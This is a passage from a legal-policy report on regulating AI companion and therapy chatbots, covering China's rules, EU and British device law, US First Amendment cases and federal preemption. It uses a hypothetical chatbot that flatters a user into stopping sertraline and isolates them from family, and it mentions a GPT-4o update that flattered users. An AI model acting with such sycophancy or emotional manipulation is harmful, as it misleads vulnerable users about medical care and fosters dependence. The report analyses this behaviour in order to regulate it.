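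The assessment covers topics including training data, hours of use, complaints, and how the service recognises and handles a crisis. It does not specifically cover sycophancy or the accuracy of health advice. A new system prompt that made Robin much friendlier might not count as new technology, so the maker could probably release it without another assessment.

The Chinese legal scholars 董 and 汪 want the measures to go further. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026), they propose an upfront risk test and separate duties for direct and indirect service providers. They also criticise the measures for using a single standard to decide who is vulnerable, and suggest considering a person's mental condition as well. The special protections currently go to minors and older people. A 30-year-old with severe depression gets only the general protections, although that person may be far more easily influenced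 than a healthy 70-year-old.

Fines are small, from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious cases or refusal to comply, and up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if someone's life or health has been harmed. A large company could easily afford that. The power to order a service to shut down is a much stronger deterrent.

### One reply in three jurisdictions

Suppose Robin is a companion app for adults. A user who has felt well for a month wants to stop taking sertraline, and Robin replies, "You know yourself better than anyone. If you feel ready to stop, trust that."

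| | EU | Great Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| If sold only for stress | Not a medical device | Probably not a device, unless its promotion or use suggests treatment | Covered as an emotional interaction service |
| If sold for depression | Class IIa or higher, with outside approval | Usually Class I, certified by the maker | Also subject to health regulators' rules |
| Does this reply break a rule on flattery or manipulation? | Probably not on its own | Device law has no such rule | Probably not on its own |
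| Check before launch | Only if it is a device | By the maker, if it is a device | Safety assessment, but not of medical accuracy |

China's rule on catering to users doesn't cover the reply, because the rule is about dependence and damaged relationships, and this user has shown neither. The emergency duties don't apply either, because the user isn't in distress. An official could call the reply psychological manipulation, but would have trouble telling manipulation from a mistake, much as in the EU.

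Regulators could act more easily if Robin's reply were slightly different. If the user's sister had urged caution, Robin might add, "She doesn't understand you the way I do. You don't need her permission." If Robin had said such things for weeks and the user had stopped confiding in anyone else, China's rule would fit well. An EU regulator would also have better evidence of a manipulative technique. But the medical advice, which is what might put the user in hospital, would be no worse.

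Only the EU would reliably require an outside assessor to review the depression version of Robin before sale. The assessor would see the problem only if the evidence included hopeful users and warm replies. The maker of the stress version could sell it in all three markets without showing anyone how it answers questions about medication.

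## Can a US government lawfully dictate a chatbot's tone?

A US government can probably dictate a chatbot's tone only in part. A state can probably stop a chatbot from claiming a licence it doesn't hold, and make it identify itself as software. A ban on flattery or guilt-tripping is much more likely to fail, because the First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to control what people say. No court appears to have ruled on a law about a chatbot's tone, so lawyers have to argue from cases about therapists, video games and social media.

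A judge would usually work through four questions:

1. Is the chatbot's output speech? If not, the First Amendment doesn't apply, and the state needs only a reasonable justification for its rule.
2. Whose speech is it? Software has no constitutional rights, so a company or a user has to claim them.
3. Does the rule target content or conduct? A duty to delete old health data regulates conduct. A ban on "I get so lonely without you" regulates content, because an official has to read the words to know whether the company broke it.
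4. How strictly should the court review the rule? Most content rules face strict scrutiny, which means the state must prove that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few rules survive.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's owner in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had allegedly fallen in love with a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. The company asked the judge to dismiss the case on free speech grounds. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, the company argued that courts had repeatedly thrown out negligence and product liability claims over harmful speech, and that a win for Garcia would violate users' right to receive the chatbot's speech.

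On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, writing that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". The title of Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) overstates the ruling, since she left the question for later. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Mondaq's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment* explains that people converse with players through game characters, and the judge was not convinced that chatbots communicate in a similar way. But she did allow the company to assert its users' right to receive speech, the Free Speech Center reports.

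In the same ruling, the judge let the product liability claims proceed only where they arose from defects in the app, such as missing age checks, not from "ideas or expressions within the app". It is hard to say whether an affectionate voice is a defect or an expression. Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the distinction nonsensical, because nobody can discuss what is wrong with such an app without discussing what it says. The judge also let a deceptive marketing claim proceed, which relied partly on characters labelled "Psychologist" and "Therapist". Goldman thinks those labels sound more like gameplay than an offer of licensed services.

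The case never produced a final answer. *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), by the free speech group FIRE, urged an early appeal, arguing that first rulings on a new technology can become the default for decades. The judge declined to send the question to a higher court. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reports that Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle this and several similar suits. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) adds that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or seek to reopen the case. This leaves one trial judge's preliminary view, which no other court has to follow.

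### Whose voice is it?

Goldman considers it obvious that strings of words are speech, and thinks the real question is who is speaking. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that AI companies are the speakers. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to display as expression, and Barthold would extend this to a company's choice of training data, alignment objectives and guardrails. The digital rights group EFF also points to users, because their instructions shape the output and they have a right to receive it. The Columbia Journalism Review, which describes a language model as "a parrot with a penchant for probability", is more sceptical.

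A company has a fairly good claim that a tone it chose is its own speech. If it writes a system prompt specifying a gentle, encouraging voice, that voice carries out a human decision. The claim is weaker for a tone that nobody chose. In April 2025, an OpenAI update unintentionally made GPT-4o flatter people. The company rolled it back once it noticed, so it could hardly call the flattery its message, though users could still say that they wanted to hear it.

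A company that calls its chatbot's warmth its own expression will also find it harder to tell a jury that it isn't responsible for what the chatbot says. Goldman suspects that this is why Character.AI relied on its users' rights instead of its own.

Even a judge who doubted that the output was speech accepted the users' argument, so a state that regulates tone should expect some First Amendment review.

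### What the Supreme Court decided about talk therapy

Kaley Chiles is a licensed counsellor in Colorado who uses only talk therapy. Some of her clients, including minors, want help to reduce same-sex attraction or to feel at ease with their bodies. A 2019 Colorado law banned licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but allowed them to offer acceptance and support. Counsellors who broke the law could be fined or lose their licences. Two lower courts upheld it, reasoning that it regulated professional conduct and affected speech only incidentally.

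In *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided on 31 March 2026, eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected the view that Chiles's speech becomes conduct because a state calls it "treatment". Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the law, as applied to her, also discriminated by viewpoint, since she could affirm a client's identity but not help to change it. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to apply a stricter test, and SCOTUSblog reports that the Court strongly hinted the ban would fail.

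The Court left some older exceptions in place. States can still punish fraud, require businesses to disclose plain facts, and regulate conduct in ways that happen to affect speech. Malpractice suits also survive, because patients must prove that a breach of duty injured them. The Court refused to add an exception for "substandard care". Gorsuch pointed out that psychiatrists once classed homosexuality as a disorder, so a state with that power could have silenced counsellors who disagreed.

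Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, argued that states have long regulated medical care even when the care consists of words. A critic writing on SCOTUSblog asks whether a state could still forbid therapists from advising suicide. Such a law might survive strict scrutiny, but the state would have to defend a rule that few people had thought debatable.

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with the majority but wrote that a health law that regulates content without favouring a viewpoint would raise "a different and more difficult question" and might deserve a less demanding test.

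*Chiles* makes one defence of AI therapy laws much weaker, though it does not decide whether software output is speech. Illinois, for example, can't avoid review by classing empathy as "therapeutic communication" and calling the result treatment. The state's better argument is that it restricts who may provide therapy and leaves licensed humans free to express any view. The Court accepted that licensing laws have traditionally set qualifications, though it noted that the first state bill to license counsellors seems to date only from 1976. Colorado also conceded that unlicensed life coaches could lawfully say what Chiles wanted to say. A state that lets a human coach hold a conversation but forbids a chatbot from holding the same one would have to explain why.

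The Court also mentioned that Chiles uses no medical devices. A state or the FDA could argue that a therapy chatbot is itself a device, so a rule about how it performs regulates a product. A company would answer that calling the chatbot a "device" merely relabels its words.

### Who has challenged these laws so far?

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have sued to block an AI therapy or companion chatbot law. Lawsuits could come soon, because most of the rules on flattery and guilt-tripping take effect in 2027 and companies can sue before a law takes effect. The Bloomberg Government commentary *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* predicts that *Chiles* will prompt many challenges to limits on what professionals can say.

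In the closest case, Elon Musk's company xAI asked a federal judge to block Minnesota's ban on technology that makes fake nude pictures of people. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that the judge refused in September, finding that the balance of harms weighed heavily in the state's favour. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) objects to the judge faulting xAI for waiting almost three months to sue. A company that wants to stop a chatbot law would be wise to file early. The case offers little guidance on tone, because the harm from a fake nude picture is much easier to show than the harm from a chatbot's compliment.

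### Four rules compared

| Rule | How a court might classify it | Likely review | The state's main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false licence claims | False factual claim, close to fraud | Light | Roleplay and fiction |
| Mandatory AI disclosure | Required statement of fact | Light if purely factual | Messages that give advice or repeat often |
| No manipulative emotional appeals | Limit on content | Probably strict | Proving harm |
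| Required accuracy under every tone | Limit on content, neutral between viewpoints | Unsettled | Deciding which medical answers are right |

A ban on false licence claims is the easiest to defend, because an official can look up a licence number and the ban suppresses no opinion. It still needs careful wording. In United States v. Alvarez (2012), the Supreme Court refused to treat all false statements as unprotected, and struck down a law under which a man had been convicted of lying about winning the Medal of Honor. A chatbot rule is safest if it covers only claims that a reasonable user would take as real, made by a company that profits from them. A rule that also covered the doctor in a hospital drama would be open to legal challenge.

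Mandatory chatbot disclosures can be compared with health warnings on social media. A federal judge blocked Colorado's warning law in November 2025. *Colo. Federal Judge Grants NetChoice Injunctive Relief In Social Media Law Dispute* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that the law required companies to tell minors about the purported health effects of social media, and that the judge thought it would probably fail strict scrutiny. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, has since quoted *Chiles* in a suit against similar warnings in Minnesota (NetChoice, 2026). It also sued New York on 13 November over what *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) calls state-scripted warnings.

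The notice "You are talking to AI" is much safer legally than those warnings because it is true and nobody disputes it. A reminder to take a break is more open to legal challenge because it gives advice. A warning that chatbots harm mental health is also more open to challenge because scientists still debate whether they do. Companies could also argue that the lighter test covers only commercial speech, and that a conversation about grief is not an advertisement. A notice at sign-up, when the company is offering a product, avoids most of that argument.

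A ban on manipulative appeals is hard to defend because it restricts what the chatbot says, and no established exception to the First Amendment clearly covers it. The state could argue that "I get so lonely without you" is false and falls under the fraud exception. But the state has no record it can check to see whether a chatbot feels lonely, and a company could say that users understand the line as fiction.

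Some bans on flattery might count as viewpoint discrimination, because they let a chatbot criticise a user's plan but not praise it. In Matal v. Tam (2017), the Supreme Court struck down a rule with the opposite bias, which denied registration to trademarks that disparaged people but not to flattering ones. States can reply that a rule against sycophancy applies whatever the user believes, so it would protect both someone who wants to stop sertraline and someone who wants to stay on it for life. That reply works better for a rule against changing answers to please the user than for a general ban on praise.

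If strict scrutiny applies, the state's biggest problem is evidence. In Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association (2011), the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the studies showed a correlation with aggression but not that the games caused it. The evidence on chatbots has a similar gap, because nobody appears to have run the randomised trial proposed earlier, which would compare warm and neutral versions. If such a trial produced clear evidence of harm, it would help a state in court.

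Lower courts have split over laws on addictive design. In December 2025 a federal judge blocked an Arkansas law that barred social media companies from using features they know cause harm. Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025) reports that the judge found the law prohibited too much protected speech. But in August 2026 a California judge refused to block limits on personalised feeds for minors. Stanciuc's *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (2026) reports that he considered such feeds a "mirror" of users' own interests and not speech. A state could make the same argument about a chatbot that reflects a user's opinions back. The comparison is imperfect, because a feed ranks other people's posts while a chatbot writes new sentences.

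The legal risk of requiring a set level of accuracy falls between that of the disclosure rule and that of the ban on manipulation. The requirement lets the maker choose any tone and doesn't favour one side of a public debate, so it is the kind of law for which Kagan suggested a less strict test. But it still penalises a company for what its chatbot says, and the majority distrusted states that turn medical consensus into law.

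A legislature could reduce that risk in three ways. It could test only well-settled facts, such as maximum doses and dangerous drug interactions. It could mainly compare a chatbot's warm answers with its neutral ones, so that the company's own neutral version would serve as much of the standard. Or it could require companies to run the test and publish the results without setting a pass mark. The last option is the easiest to defend, but it would let a company sell a chatbot that did badly.

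### Can a law define "manipulative"?

Laws also have to be clear. A court can strike down a law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it gives officials so little guidance that they can punish whoever they like. Courts are stricter about this when a law affects speech, because people who are unsure of the limit tend to say less. A company worried about a ban on "flattery" might stop its chatbot from telling a depressed user that getting out of bed was an achievement.

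NetChoice raised a similar objection when it sued Vermont in November 2026 over a law on the design of websites that children use. According to *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law* (Sugue, 2026), NetChoice complained that the rules do not clearly define "proportionate" age checks or offer a safe harbour to companies that choose one method over another.

The best approach is for the law to describe behaviour that anyone can observe. For example, a law might bar a chatbot from saying that it will be lonely or hurt, or that leaving is unkind, when a user says they want to stop. That wording would prohibit "Already? I get so lonely without you" but allow "Good night, sleep well." Washington and Oregon already take roughly this approach. The regulator could add a safe harbour for a company whose chatbot gives prohibited replies in fewer than, say, five of 1,000 simulated goodbyes.

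Similarly, a chatbot can be defined as sycophantic if its medical advice changes when only the answer the user hopes for has changed. Graders could apply that definition without agreeing on how much praise is too much. General words can also become clear over time. Federal law has banned "deceptive" business practices since 1938, and decades of cases have given companies a good idea of what the word covers.

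A company could avoid even a precisely worded goodbye rule by using a line the rule doesn't mention, such as "I have a surprise for you tomorrow." A ban clear enough to survive a vagueness challenge can also still violate the First Amendment. Listing forbidden sentiments makes it more obvious that the state is regulating content, and the state would need evidence of harm to satisfy strict scrutiny.

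### Federal efforts to override state AI laws

Congress could override state chatbot laws, but it has repeatedly failed to agree on how. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a pause on state AI laws in July 2025. An attempt to put an override into a defence bill failed that December.

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Executive Order to Combat State AI Regulation* describes the order's AI Litigation Task Force, a Justice Department team set up to challenge state AI laws. One ground for challenge is that the laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made that argument harder in 2023, when it rejected a challenge to California's rules on pork from out-of-state farms. The order also required the Commerce Department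 to list burdensome state laws by March 2026, and the law firm ZwillGen (2025) expected the targets to include impact assessments and transparency rules. The risk assessments in California's SB 1119 resemble these impact assessments.

An executive order alone cannot cancel a state law. ZwillGen notes that state AI laws stay enforceable unless a court or Congress acts. As of late 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed a general override, and the Justice Department does not appear to have sued over an AI therapy or companion chatbot law.

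The order partly exempts state laws on child safety, but not those on health. JD Supra's *White House Executive Order* quotes the list of exempt topics: child safety, computing and data centre infrastructure, state governments' own use of AI, and others to be decided later. ZwillGen describes child safety as exempt from the whole override effort. But as Arroyo explains on the legal site Lawfare, the exemption limits what the president's advisers may propose to Congress. It does not clearly stop the task force from suing. New York's limits on flattering minors are therefore fairly safe from the proposed legislation, while Illinois's therapy law and Utah's rules for mental health chatbots are not exempt, since they also protect adults.

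The order also directs the Federal Trade Commission to explain when state laws that require changes to an AI model's "truthful outputs" conflict with the federal ban on deception. This theory would not fit most rules on persona and tone well, because a false licence number isn't a truthful output and an accuracy requirement would make outputs more truthful. But a company might use the theory against a flattery rule by claiming that its chatbot's praise was deserved.

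Under existing federal medical device law, states generally may not add their own safety requirements to a device when specific federal requirements cover the same risk. If the FDA authorised a therapy chatbot and attached special controls on how it talks, its maker could argue that some state rules no longer applied to it. The FDA has not authorised any such chatbot, so no maker can use that argument yet.
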